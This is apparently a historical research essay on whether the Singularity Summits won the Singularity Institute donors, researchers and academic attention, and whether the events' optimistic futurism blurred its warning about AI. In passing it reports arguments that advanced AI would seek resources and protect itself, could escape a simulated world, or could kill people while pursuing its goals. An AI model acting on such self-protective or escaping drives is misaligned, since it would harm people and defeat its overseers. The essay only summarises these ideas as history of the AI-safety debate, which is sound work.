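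In a May 2011 phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited and published, Tallinn said the Summit was useful as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. This shows that he was glad to support the Summit, but not that it recruited him. If it did play a larger part, the benefit was very large, because by 2018 he had funded between 10 and 20 organisations and projects concerned with existential risk.

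| Donor | Known giving | Contact with the Summit | Did the Summit bring them in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Match of up to $100,000 in 2005–06; $125,000 in 2007; $250,000 in 2010–11 | Helped to found it in 2006 | No |
| Robert Zahra | $123,000 in 2007; joint match in 2011 | Unknown | Possibly |
| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 in 2007; joint match in 2011 | Unknown | Possibly |
| Jaan Tallinn | Joint match of up to $125,000 in 2010–11 | Spoke in 2011 and 2012 | Probably not |
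| Tomer Kagan | Amount unknown | Date unknown | Yes, according to Muehlhauser |

Kagan is the strongest evidence that the Summits brought in donors. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) described the Summit as a mainstream conference that "brings in people who end up making significant contributions to the movement". His two examples were Kagan, by then a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who contributed academic work.

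Muehlhauser was defending the institute against a critic and had reason to pick a favorable example, but was also likely to know how a board member had come to the institute. The reply doesn't include a date or an amount. Quixey, the search company that Kagan ran, was among the backers of the 2011 match, so the donations had probably started by then. Kagan might have found the institute anyway, as a technology entrepreneur in the Bay Area, where it had many supporters.

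### Raising money around the event

Besides introducing the institute to strangers, the Summit helped it look after its existing donors. Thiel and Tallinn both spoke at Summits. Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, backed the 2011 match and spoke at a smaller Summit in Salt Lake City that year. He told the audience that his attitude to making money had changed in 2008, after he met particular people. Reinhart thought the Summit's visibility would also plant "seeds for future fund raising".

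The institute also used the Summit in its appeals. In the December 2010 campaign, Anissimov listed the Summit as one of the year's successes. The attendance figure in that appeal was over 600, well below the 800 to 1,000 that the institute gave elsewhere. If the lower figure is right, the event took in about $265 per attendee and drew fewer potential donors. The summer 2011 matching campaign, which was partly meant to help stage the next Summit, ended about six weeks before that Summit began.

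That winter the institute asked for another $100,000, and readers were slow to donate. Louie Helm (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, put the New York Summit at the top of the year's accomplishments and the next Summit at the top of the future plans. A LessWrong reader thought this undersold the institute. The reader pointed out that the Summit usually broke even or made a little money, so one more dollar would not "make or break" it, and wanted to hear about the team and what its researchers were working on.

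The reader was right about this audience. An event that pays for itself gives people little reason to fund it, except to cover deposits due before the tickets sell. It works better as proof that the institute can run something well. Reinhart, for example, was impressed by the Summit's finances and decided to donate, but had come to the institute through LessWrong and had first pledged money for its rationality training.

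Other evidence also points to LessWrong as the better source of small donors. During the 2010–11 match, readers announced their gifts in the comments under Anissimov's appeal. One donor noticed that the campaign's progress bar stood at $8,500 when the gifts announced in that thread came to about $6,700. Another reader said they had mailed a cheque for $13,200.

A thread on LessWrong will overstate LessWrong's contribution, since donors who came through the Summit would have had no reason to post there. The $8,500 was also an early total. Still, it would be odd for so much of the early money to come from one website if hundreds of Summit attendees were giving at the same rate. At least one supporter approved of the conferences, writing in the summer 2011 comments that the institute was doing "pretty much the right thing" by organising conferences and writing papers. The same person hoped to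 see other readers in New York.

The institute's staff gave more credit for fundraising to other projects. In February 2011 they told Karnofsky that the Fellows programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", and claimed nothing similar for the Summit. Six months later, the strategic plan gave the rationality community more credit for funding than it gave the Summit. Since staff linked donations to particular activities, they would probably have mentioned a clear stream of gifts from Summit attendees if they had seen one.

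### Nobody kept the records

They might not have seen one, however, because the institute still had no working donor database. The claim about the Fellows programme therefore also relied on memory. Staff were more likely to remember a donor who had lived with them for two months than someone who sat in the audience at a Summit and later sent $200 through PayPal.

To compile a public list of people who had given $1,000 or more, Anissimov went through thousands of PayPal records by hand. The files mixed Summit ticket payments with donations, and Anissimov had to separate them by eye.

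The same messy records may once have allowed a partial answer. If the PayPal files had names for both ticket buyers and donors, someone could have counted how many people bought a ticket before their first gift. The institute doesn't seem to have done this, or to have surveyed donors about where they first heard of it. The count would have overstated the Summit's effect, since many LessWrong readers bought tickets and would have given anyway. But a low count would have been strong evidence that the event did little for fundraising.

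### Holden Karnofsky, the donor adviser who stayed unconvinced

Karnofsky is a useful test case because he wrote down his opinion of the institute before and after the 2010 Summit. His opinion also mattered more than an ordinary attendee's, because some people who followed GiveWell's advice had been asking about the institute.

In June 2010 he announced on the GiveWell Blog that he would attend that year's Summit, and encouraged interested readers to go too. He already thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong choice for a donor. Everything he knew about the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Vassar, so the Summit had not introduced him to it either.

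It is not certain that he went, and if he did, it made little visible difference. At the end of August, about two weeks after the Summit, he was still debating with readers under the same post. He did not mention the event, and wrote that he found the arguments for charities working on existential risk "very uncompelling" and could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any particular threshold.

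When Karnofsky interviewed staff the following February, he accepted that unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one would be astronomically good, but he doubted that this team could do anything about it. He wanted to see achievements that would impress outsiders, such as patents, publications or commercial products, and suggested speech recognition or translation software. Staff replied that publishing general insights into how to build AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky observed that many impressive people were loosely connected to the institute ("e.g., speaking at the Singularity Summit"), but that few endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

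Karnofsky noticed the Summits' famous speakers but also saw that they stopped short of endorsing the institute, which is a serious problem for the idea that they lent it legitimacy. Staff answered by naming Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest supporters. Karnofsky had not heard of Tallinn's support and said that talking with Tallinn might change his mind.

The institute handled the meeting badly. Staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, even though he advises donors. In the comments on the winter appeal in December 2011, Helm said that the main interviewee, Jasen Murray, had been running a student programme and knew nothing about the finances. Helm called it "a complete lie" to describe the conversation as an interview with the institute.

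Karnofsky replied that Vassar had set up the meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and Willey had both corrected the notes before publication. His account is more convincing, since the published notes credit Willey with corrections. The episode suggests that the institute often had trouble following up with donors. A Summit could interest somebody in its work, but staff then had to know what they wanted money for.

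Karnofsky talked to Tallinn in May 2011. Tallinn saw a double-digit percentage chance of people dying in an AI disaster, and said that doing nothing would be much worse than starting too early. But he also said the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what happened. Afterwards Karnofsky still disagreed with the institute. He attributed his differences with Tallinn mostly to philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and to intuitions about how people would use AI, in remarks that a LessWrong reader posted under the title *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*.

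His full critique came a year later. Karnofsky (2012) made three main objections to the institute's case:

- Suppose the institute designed an AI that it believed to be Friendly, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument. Karnofsky still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because a small error could be fatal and nobody would have tested the theory first.
- The institute had neglected "tool" AI. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A very capable AI could likewise calculate the best action and report it, which Karnofsky thought would be much safer than an "agent" that carries the action out.
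- Future technology would probably change the problem beyond recognition. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

He also criticised the organisation for weak arguments, too few tests of its own ability, and the 2009 theft. He declined to recommend the institute and argued that withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. He said people who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for a better charity.

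No conference could have answered the three main objections, because they called for careful written arguments. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had not written enough of these. In reply to the point about tools, he and Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI would have hidden dangers too, so building one safely would take the same experts. Muehlhauser added that somebody would eventually build an agent anyway, because agents are more powerful.

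Karnofsky mentions the Summit in his critique under a different complaint, that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil as supporters, but he had watched both speak at Summits and got the impression that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard from both. He thought they might be supporting the institute because of the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology, rather than because they shared its views on Friendly AI.

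If Karnofsky was right about Thiel, the Summit helped keep a donor who supplied more than a third of the institute's income, and the institute could spend that money on Friendly AI whatever Thiel's reasons for giving it. But the same talks weakened the institute's case with Karnofsky, who was looking for people who agreed with it. Karnofsky was guessing at Thiel's motives, and he said that a clear public statement from either man would shift his view somewhat.

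Muehlhauser agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, to his knowledge, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. In 2010 alone it had put 22 scientists and other speakers on stage. Asking them would have taken very little effort, though most would presumably have declined to endorse Friendly AI.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI research. He named LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, but not the Summit. Muehlhauser added the Summit as an example of necessary movement-building. He argued that a proper Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that the institute first had to find the people who would provide both. That order was reasonable, but after six Summits the institute was spending about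 $1.3 million a year in total, and Muehlhauser could point to Kagan as a donor it had found through the event.

Karnofsky and the institute were still talking in January 2014, more than a year after the sale of the Summit, when he met Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and others to discuss strategy. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) contains the 41-page edited transcript.

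## Did the Summits recruit researchers and win over academics?

The Summits' clearest success with academics was David Chalmers. He said that an invitation to speak had led him to think further about the singularity, and he then wrote a widely discussed paper on it. None of the institute's best-known early staff seems to have joined because of a Summit. Most came through a group in New York, the LessWrong community or the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought volunteers to live and work with the staff.

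No survey seems to have measured what share of early AI safety researchers came in through the Summit, so the evidence consists of individual stories. These may understate the Summit's role, because people tend to remember the friend or essay that persuaded them and may forget a talk they watched online a year earlier. But the stories would have to be badly wrong for the Summit to have been a main route into the field.

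### How the staff arrived

| Person | Later role | Route | Possible part of the Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Shulman | Researcher | New York group, then volunteering | None known |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | New York group | Became an intern a month before the 2009 Summit |
| Jasen Murray | Head of the Visiting Fellows | New York group | None known |
| Anna Salamon | Researcher | Unclear | Spoke in 2009, when already on the staff |
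| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director | LessWrong, then Visiting Fellows | None known |
| Kaj Sotala | Researcher | Visiting Fellows | None known |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, later at OpenAI | Probably LessWrong | None known |

Vassar began building the New York group in 2006–07. In MIRI's January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser thanked Vassar for the Summit but wrote that Vassar's most significant contribution may have been creating "a street-level movement" where there had mostly been internet discussions. He named Shulman, Willey and Murray as early members in New York who later joined the staff. Muehlhauser had no reason to play down the Summit, since the institute had just sold it and he praised it in the same newsletter.

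The Summit first came to New York in October 2009, two or three years after the group started, so that event can't have created the group. Members could still have travelled to an earlier Summit or watched the recordings. Shulman was certainly involved before 2009, since he wrote a guest post in late 2008 for Hanson and Yudkowsky's online debate over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. He had studied philosophy at Harvard, gone to law school at New York University and worked at Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, according to a biography on World Transformed.

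Willey's case is a little different because her internship began just before the New York Summit. Even if friends had introduced her to the institute, the Summit may have given her work to do there.

It is less clear how Salamon came to the institute. The host of the 2009 Summit introduced her as one of the latest additions to the research staff, and she had already helped Vassar and Shulman start the Visiting Fellows programme that June. An earlier Summit could have interested her in the institute, but no evidence suggests that one did.

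Soon after becoming executive director, Muehlhauser (2011) described in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* how he had joined the institute. In March 2011, before he had any position there, he wrote a LessWrong post on how the institute could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid fellow, until Louie Helm, then a volunteer, called him on Skype and persuaded him to apply. By his account, he was running the organisation within nine months of that first contact.

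Christiano was never on the institute's regular staff, but he became one of the most influential researchers in the field. When asked in *AMA* in 2021 how to get started, he recalled an early piece he had written, a side observation from theoretical computer science that he thought might amuse LessWrong readers. He was not proud of it and did not know whether it had helped him meet people. By November 2011 he was close enough to the institute that Muehlhauser named him, along with Nick Bostrom, as someone whose advice on strategy was worth more than a public discussion.

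### A house in Santa Clara

The Visiting Fellows programme recruited researchers deliberately, while the Summit could do so only by chance. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers lived together in a house in Santa Clara and worked on projects related to existential risk. That December, Salamon invited more people in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). The institute would pay for their room, board and, if necessary, airfare. They could work on decision theory, write papers on AI risk or improve the LessWrong wiki, and discuss their careers with the staff.

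Salamon soon reported that 19 people had emailed her about it. That was far fewer than the 800 or so people at a Summit, but these 19 were offering to spend weeks or months on the institute's work. Some had needed encouragement, and several readers said that Yudkowsky's old document on what it would take to program a Friendly AI had convinced them that the institute only wanted geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky agreed that the document needed updating, and said that Salamon and others from Vassar's circle could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

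Another reader, aged 18, had read many essays and watched many videos without realising that anybody was working on these problems. The invitation made the work feel real. This is only one comment, and the videos may not have been from Summits, but it shows how someone could take in much of the institute's outreach without thinking of joining.

Volunteers from the programme also did practical work for the Summit. One fellow, a software developer from Sweden, helped with the Summit website in 2009, then looked for a job in the Bay Area so that he could donate and join more projects. The following May, Salamon (2010) told applicants in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that they would help at that August's Summit. She also listed Summit videos fourth among six introductions to the institute. The videos may have helped some people decide to apply, but the invitation itself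 went out on LessWrong.

At least one of the fellows became an important researcher for the institute. Sotala, who co-wrote most of the research fellows' peer-reviewed papers in 2012, was staying at the house in spring 2010. That spring, Yudkowsky asked Sotala to sit with him during writing sessions because company helped Yudkowsky write.

### Where the institute looked for researchers

The institute's own plans fit these stories. In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute gave the rationality community more credit than the Summit for bringing in talent. The plan also has a separate list of ways to find people who could solve problems in Friendly AI. That list leaves out the Summit but includes visiting universities, getting to know professors, and going to the Math Olympiad and the programming contest Top Coder.

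Yudkowsky also looked outside the Summits for the contacts he would need to build a Friendly AI team. In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky hoped to make some at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, which Google was hosting. This was a sensible place to look because the people at a technical conference wrote AI programs, whereas most of a Summit audience had come to hear about the future.

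LessWrong had not solved the recruitment problem either. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011) pointed out that Yudkowsky's years of blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Someone, apparently Shulman, replied that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest, and that some had started PhDs in AI. But the institute had no core team or research programme for them to join.

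This partly excuses the Summit. A brilliant student who left the 2008 Summit wanting to work on Friendly AI would have found very few jobs and, before June 2009, no fellowship programme. Someone who started a PhD would not appear in the institute's list of staff. Shulman's reply is still discouraging about the event. He also listed what would help to recruit a world-class team: a successful rationality book, better recruiting staff, an established group and endorsements from relevant celebrities. The institute still lacked those endorsements after six Summits full of well-known speakers.

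Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction has a better-documented record than the Summits. Muehlhauser estimated that, contrary to his expectations, it brought "several valuable new people" into the community and perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the summer 2011 matching campaign. Nobody at the institute offered similar estimates for the Summit.

### How David Chalmers came to write about the singularity

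Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he headlined the October 2009 Summit with Kurzweil. The institute seems to have wanted more serious speakers that year. A LessWrong notice, *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), said the organisers were "really trying to raise the intellectual level". The programme also included the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

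The talk was called "Simulation and the singularity". Chalmers turned it into a paper of almost 60 pages, which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the next year. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the word to mean I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and cites Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools. He presents the argument in three steps:

- Within centuries, people will build a machine that is at least as intelligent as an average person.
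- Within decades of that, there will be machines more intelligent than any human.
- Within a few more decades, machines will have outstripped the cleverest people by about as much as those people outstrip mice.

Each step assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. One of Chalmers's arguments for the first step is that if the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will count as AI. Some philosophers think that no computer could do what a brain does, in some cases because they believe the brain relies on unusual quantum processes. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use the same processes, since his argument does not require it to be an ordinary computer.

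He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He considered software a bigger obstacle than hardware, so he did not trust forecasts that extended trends in computing power. On this point he was closer to the institute than to Kurzweil, his fellow headliner. He listed both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results, and discussed in the paper how to make a good outcome more likely.

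Chalmers writes in a footnote to the paper that he "was spurred to think further about these issues" by the invitation to the 2009 Summit. The ideas had interested him since he was a student, and he had first heard the word "singularity" in 1997. He thanks many people at the event for discussion, and Shulman and Vassar for comments on the paper.

Chalmers's account is unusually good evidence that the Summit had an effect. He wrote it within about a year, before anyone was arguing over the Summit's legacy, and he had little to gain by saying it. But he credits the invitation with reviving an old interest, so he might have written about the singularity eventually anyway, or after an invitation to one of the institute's smaller workshops. A headline slot in New York was probably more tempting than a workshop, and the discussions with Vassar and Shulman show that the institute followed up well.

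The paper then reached people outside the Summits' audience. Chalmers discussed its ideas in talks at eight places, including West Point, New York University and Delhi. The Oxford Martin School advertised one of these talks, in May 2010, as including a discussion of "the best strategies for ensuring a good outcome" (*Lecture*, 2010). In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper, along with a reply by Chalmers. At least five of the respondents had spoken at the same Summit as Chalmers: Goertzel, Hanson, Hutter, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber. Shulman and Bostrom wrote another response. So the debate was partly among people who already took the subject seriously, but it also drew in philosophers from outside that circle, such as Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz.

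MIRI later said that Chalmers's two papers had introduced the topic to mainstream philosophers. That is fair if it means the papers got many of them to discuss it. Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since 1998, and Chalmers cites him, but Chalmers also notes that academics had mostly ignored the idea. He called their resistance "a shame" and wrote the first paper partly to overcome it.

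In November 2011 Muehlhauser described a new paper he had co-written as the first to summarise many of the institute's main arguments in a clear academic form, "excepting Chalmers". For more than a year, then, the best academic introduction to the institute's central argument was a paper by Chalmers, a Summit speaker. The institute's staff could have written one earlier, but philosophers would probably have paid less attention to it.

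### Omohundro, Miller, Marcus and Tegmark

The other academics the institute claimed as successes are weaker cases, mainly because there seems to be no known statement from them like Chalmers's footnote.

Omohundro, a former computer science professor, was already working on his subject before he spoke at the 2007 Summit. Preparing the talk may still have helped him develop the argument he published the following year, that AI systems with very different goals would seek resources and protect themselves.

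James Miller, an economist at Smith College, spoke at the 2008 Summit on how society would react to the singularity. Soon afterwards he contributed to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The Summit could have influenced him, but he was probably already interested in the singularity, since the institute would be unlikely to invite an economist to speak on it otherwise. In 2011 he explained his high opinion of the institute by pointing to Yudkowsky's writing, most of which he had read. At the time, he was using some of it to end his game theory classes and was writing a book about the singularity.

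Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, may be the best example after Chalmers of an academic the Summits won over. His 2009 talk was about the fallibility of the human mind, and by January 2013 he was writing about AI safety for a general audience. The physicist Max Tegmark spoke in 2011 on the future of life in the cosmos, and by early 2013 he had a forthcoming book with a section on the singularity. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, with Tallinn and others. Tallinn had also spoken at the 2011 Summit, but it is unclear whether the event contributed to their partnership.

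MIRI credited Vassar with building relationships with Chalmers, Marcus and Tegmark, but did not say how much the Summit had contributed. The Summit probably helped, since an invitation to speak is an easy way to start such a relationship. That does not show that the Summit persuaded Marcus or Tegmark to worry about AI.

Chris Olah, who later became a leading researcher on how neural networks work inside and co-founded Anthropic, appeared at the 2012 Summit. He was there as one of several Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel paid to pursue their own projects instead of going to college. MIRI's programme lists the session under the fellows' names, with no topic. Olah does not seem to have credited the Summit with his later safety work, so he should not count as one of its successes without better evidence.

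### Famous names on the programme

Only a small share of speakers did anything further for the institute's mission, at least in public. MIRI's list of talks names more than 80 people who appeared at the first five Summits, including a few staff and moderators. The Singularity Institute singled out three in its 2011 plan, but only as examples, so others may also have gone on to relevant work. Some speakers, such as Bostrom, were already doing such work before they appeared.

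Many speakers had no particular reason to take up AI risk. In 2012 Steven Pinker spoke about the history of violence, Temple Grandin about different ways of thinking, and Linda Avey about personal genomics. Talks like these could attract and please an audience without making the speakers more interested in Friendly AI.

In its plan, the institute wrote that a record of prestigious speakers, including Kurzweil, Douglas Hofstadter and Stephen Wolfram, "makes it easier to recruit popular speakers and sustain the event". That record may have helped to attract Chalmers, but it mostly helped the institute to hold more Summits.

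In February 2011, Karnofsky remarked on how few of these speakers endorsed the mission, but he was more bothered by the opinions of people who should have been better judges than he was. He told the staff that the famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, while those he knew personally tended to disagree for the same reasons he did. The staff pointed to Thiel and Tallinn as people who did endorse the institute and mentioned that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community, but they did not name a Summit speaker who had changed their mind.

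### Did any academics respect the institute's research?

LessWrong readers raised the same problem in November 2011, when Muehlhauser asked for questions about the institute. In one of the most popular comments, a reader called quartz wrote that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research, and asked how it could then expect professors to help it find recruits. Quartz cited Yudkowsky's statement in his recent Summit talk that building Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, quartz argued, ordinary AI researchers should have been able to recognise good work by the institute, and they did not.

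Miller answered first, giving his position and his doctorate from Chicago, and said he believed the research was good. When another reader asked which research he meant, Miller named Yudkowsky's writings and two papers by Shulman, one written with Bostrom.

Someone who replied at greater length under Muehlhauser's post wrote that Chalmers and several other philosophers considered the institute's work on decision theory a major advance, though Chalmers was frustrated that the institute had not done more to tell academics about it. Omohundro, Miller and Bostrom had said that the institute's work helped their own, according to the same reply. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue, had named Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration for his dissertation, along with books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student at Rutgers, had said that discussions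 with the staff helped him greatly. The commenter admitted that these people were a minority and that the institute was not well integrated with academia.

Four of the six had spoken at a Summit, but only Chalmers had said that a Summit invitation made a difference. Bostrom and Omohundro were already working on the subject before they spoke there, and Miller credited Yudkowsky's writing. Williams was inspired by a text from 2001, five years before the first Summit. Beckstead was asking about existential risks on the GiveWell Blog in June 2010, and what he valued was talking to the staff.

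The list also did not really answer quartz's question about researchers in AI and machine learning, because only one of the six, Omohundro, had worked in that field. Peter Norvig, Rodney Brooks, Hutter and Schmidhuber had all spoken at Summits, and any of them would have been a much better answer.

Muehlhauser responded in his video that December. He had once shared the worry about journals, but changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area. Publishing in a journal could delay a paper by four months to two years, and take dozens of hours of revision that the author could have spent on new ideas. More people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. He wanted more research, but mostly as blog posts and working papers, and thought that 30 to 40 papers remained to be written.

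That was a reasonable way to save a small staff's time, but it made the Summit less useful for winning over academics. A professor who wanted to check the argument of a talk would have found few papers to read or cite. When a reader asked what a great mathematician could do for the institute, Muehlhauser listed several open problems, such as how an AI that can rewrite its own code should make decisions. He said the institute lacked the researchers and money to write them up in full technical detail, and recommended Yudkowsky's 2011 Summit talk instead.

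## Did optimistic futurism weaken the warning about AI?

Optimistic futurism weakened the warning about AI and sometimes made the institute look silly, but it rarely reversed the message. Only about three of the 28 talks at the 2009 Summit were mainly about AI risk, and one of 15 in 2012. Several journalists who covered the 2009 event still noticed that the institute thought AI could be deadly, but at least one listener drew the opposite lesson and called for faster AI development.

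The damage to the institute's reputation is harder to measure. Critics mocked its connection with Kurzweil and compared its supporters to a religious movement. But many of them rejected its central argument about AI, and presumably would have even if it had never held a conference.

### How many talks were about AI risk?

A July 2009 press release from Singularity Summit (2009) advertised the conference as "devoted to the better understanding of increasing intelligence and accelerating change", not as a warning about AI. But the first speaker, Salamon, told the audience in *Shaping the intelligence explosion* that she would not talk about Moore's law or other models of accelerating change.

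The table below sorts the talks by subject to show which of the two was closer to the rest of the programme. "AI risk" covers talks mainly about the harm that very capable AI could do, or how to prevent it. "Other AI" covers talks mainly about how AI works, how to build it or when it will arrive, including talks about digital copies of human brains. "Something else" covers all other talks.

The talks come from MIRI's lists, excluding introductions and group sessions. The 2009 count also includes Ned Seeman's talk on DNA, which is missing from MIRI's list but appears in the full programme in Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*. Where a title was unclear, attendees' notes helped to classify the talk, especially science blogger Razib Khan's post for *Discover* magazine, also titled *Singularity Summit 2009*.

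| Main subject | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 3 (11%): Salamon (two talks), Yudkowsky | 1 (7%): Muehlhauser |
| Other AI | 9 (32%): Arel, Chalmers, Goertzel, Hutter, Koene, Sandberg, Schmidhuber, Templeton, Wolfram with Benford | 6 (40%): Armstrong, Hanson, Kurzweil, Mitchell, Norvig, Vinge |
| Something else | 16 (57%): Benford, Boyden, de Grey, Dickens, Drescher, Hameroff, Hanson, Kurzweil (two), Marcus, Nagy, Nielsen (two), Seeman, Thiel, Wolf | 8 (53%): Avey, Galef, Grandin, Kahneman, Pinker, Tallinn, Wilbanks, Zimmer |
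| Total | 28 | 15 |

Several of these choices are debatable. In 2009, Yudkowsky spoke about the mistakes people make when they think about large risks, and Salamon's second talk was about how to decide what is worth thinking about. The 2009 figure could be as low as one if only Salamon's opening talk counts as AI risk, or as high as five if the count includes these two talks as well as those by Chalmers, who discussed how to keep an AI from escaping a simulated world, and Goertzel, who spoke about "beneficial" AI.

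For 2012, the number of talks on AI risk could be as high as four. Vinge asked in his title who was afraid of "first movers", and the moderator introduced Armstrong, who gave the talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), as a researcher on the risks and possibilities of AI. Tallinn's talk on metaphysics may also have touched on AI risk. Even with the generous figures, more than 70% of the talks in each year were mainly about something else.

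Talk titles alone are weaker evidence, but they suggest that AI risk had a larger share of the programme in the early summits. In 2006, two of 11 talks were clearly about AI risk, one by Bostrom and one by Yudkowsky. In 2007, about three of 19 were: Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, Omohundro on self-improving AI, and J. Storrs Hall on revising Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. No title on MIRI's 2008 list is about AI risk, and the 2010 and 2011 lists have one each. In the 2010 talk, the robot designer David Hanson argued that characters were the key to Friendly AI.

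The drop came in the year the institute began trying to raise money from the event. The broader programme may have been a way to sell tickets. Later, in 2012, Anissimov said the organisers had made an extra effort to find speakers from a wide range of backgrounds, according to Gizmodo (2012). That year's press release, published by RoboticsTomorrow, lists AI third among the Summit's technologies, after robotics and regenerative medicine.

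Outside speakers did not crowd out the warning, because the institute controlled the programme and did not always use its own slots for AI risk. In 2010 Yudkowsky's talk was titled "Simplified humanism and positive futurism", and Vassar spoke on "The Darwinian method". In *The Singularity Wars*, a history of the institute, longtime follower Joshua Fox (2013) wrote that the Summit was "always off-topic" and that even the institute's own speakers often strayed into rationality or the scientific process. "Off-topic" is fair if the topic was AI risk, but a bit harsh if it was AI in general, since 43% of the talks in 2009 and 47% in 2012 were about AI in some way.

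The institute did give AI risk prominent slots in 2009. Salamon opened and closed the conference, and Yudkowsky spoke just before the closing talk. Institute staff gave all three AI risk talks that year and the only one in 2012. Very few of the famous guests who drew the crowd devoted a talk to the danger.

### Did the audience hear encouragement?

Salamon's opening talk in 2009 was probably the clearest statement of AI risk at any Summit, so it is a good test of what an audience could take away. She made four claims:

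- Intelligence can radically transform the world, because a smarter agent finds more ways to rearrange things to suit its goals.
- An intelligence explosion may be sudden. People can copy and edit software quickly, so digital minds could improve far faster than human ones.
- An uncontrolled explosion "would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about".
- A controlled one could save us. It would be difficult, but it is worth attention.

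The third claim follows from the first. An AI will have some goal, and the present arrangement of matter, people included, is unlikely to be the best one for it. Most ways of rearranging people would kill them. Salamon considered the hope that an AI would keep people as trading partners, but answered that it could design better ones. Others hoped it would leave people alone, as people leave ants alone. She pointed out that people have left fewer things alone as they have found new uses for them.

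Salamon's remedy was to design a mind that is predictable and wants the right things. She compared this to building a bridge, since an engineer needs only one design that works and doesn't have to predict how every possible bridge would behave. The designers would have to get it right the first time. Her talk was not Kurzweilian, but even it ended with a reason to build a superhuman AI, provided it was done very carefully. Khan thought she had hurried the ending, where she explained how hard it would be to take that care, and that the audience might have missed some points.

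The clearest case of someone taking encouragement from the conference is a response to its two closing talks, in which Yudkowsky and Salamon both argued that people make bad decisions. *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a post for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, connected their argument to a talk by the roboticist Ron Arkin. He had said that even a crude AI might make better ethical choices on a battlefield than soldiers do, because "it's a low bar". The post concluded that the Singularity Institute's researchers had given, perhaps unintentionally, "one of the best arguments for developing AI as fast as possible", since an AI would not need to be superintelligent to improve on human decisions.

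This almost reverses the institute's argument. A machine that reasons better than people will make better decisions for them only if it has the right goals. Otherwise its better reasoning makes it more dangerous. Salamon had explained this at length the day before, but the closing talks seem to have relied on the audience to remember it. The writer also praised Salamon for concluding that people should put much more effort into AI and other "Singularity" technologies, including nanotechnology. If she did ask for more effort on AI, she presumably meant making it safe.

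The writer was already familiar with the subject before the Summit. They had worked on a similar theory of decision-making in the 1990s, knew what Friendly AI was, and had a motto about AI to apply. They also thought that future AIs might matter morally as much as people, or more, and complained that Salamon's calculation left out the value of the AIs' own lives. Someone with those views might have favoured faster development after almost any talk. The post is evidence that the warning was easy to misread, but not that the optimists on the programme caused the misreading.

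Other people on stage treated AI as a goal to reach quickly. During a 2009 panel on the scientific method, the moderator asked whether scientists should be working on achieving AI instead of doing science. Ari Schulman reported the question in his live blog for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of new technology. According to the same blog, Kurzweil told the audience that if everything was going to hell, exponentially growing technologies "will save us". Thiel asked people to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. The list began with robots killing everyone, included bioterrorism and nuclear war, and ended with the singularity taking too long to happen.

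Still, several reporters at the same Summit heard the danger clearly. Ross's page has shortened versions of their articles:

- Stuart Fox of *Popular Science* wrote that Salamon considered smarter-than-human AI inevitable and dangerous, and wanted people to start at once on building it to help humans. He also noticed a "pervasive fear" of extermination by AI among those who doubted a more cheerful account from Wolfram.
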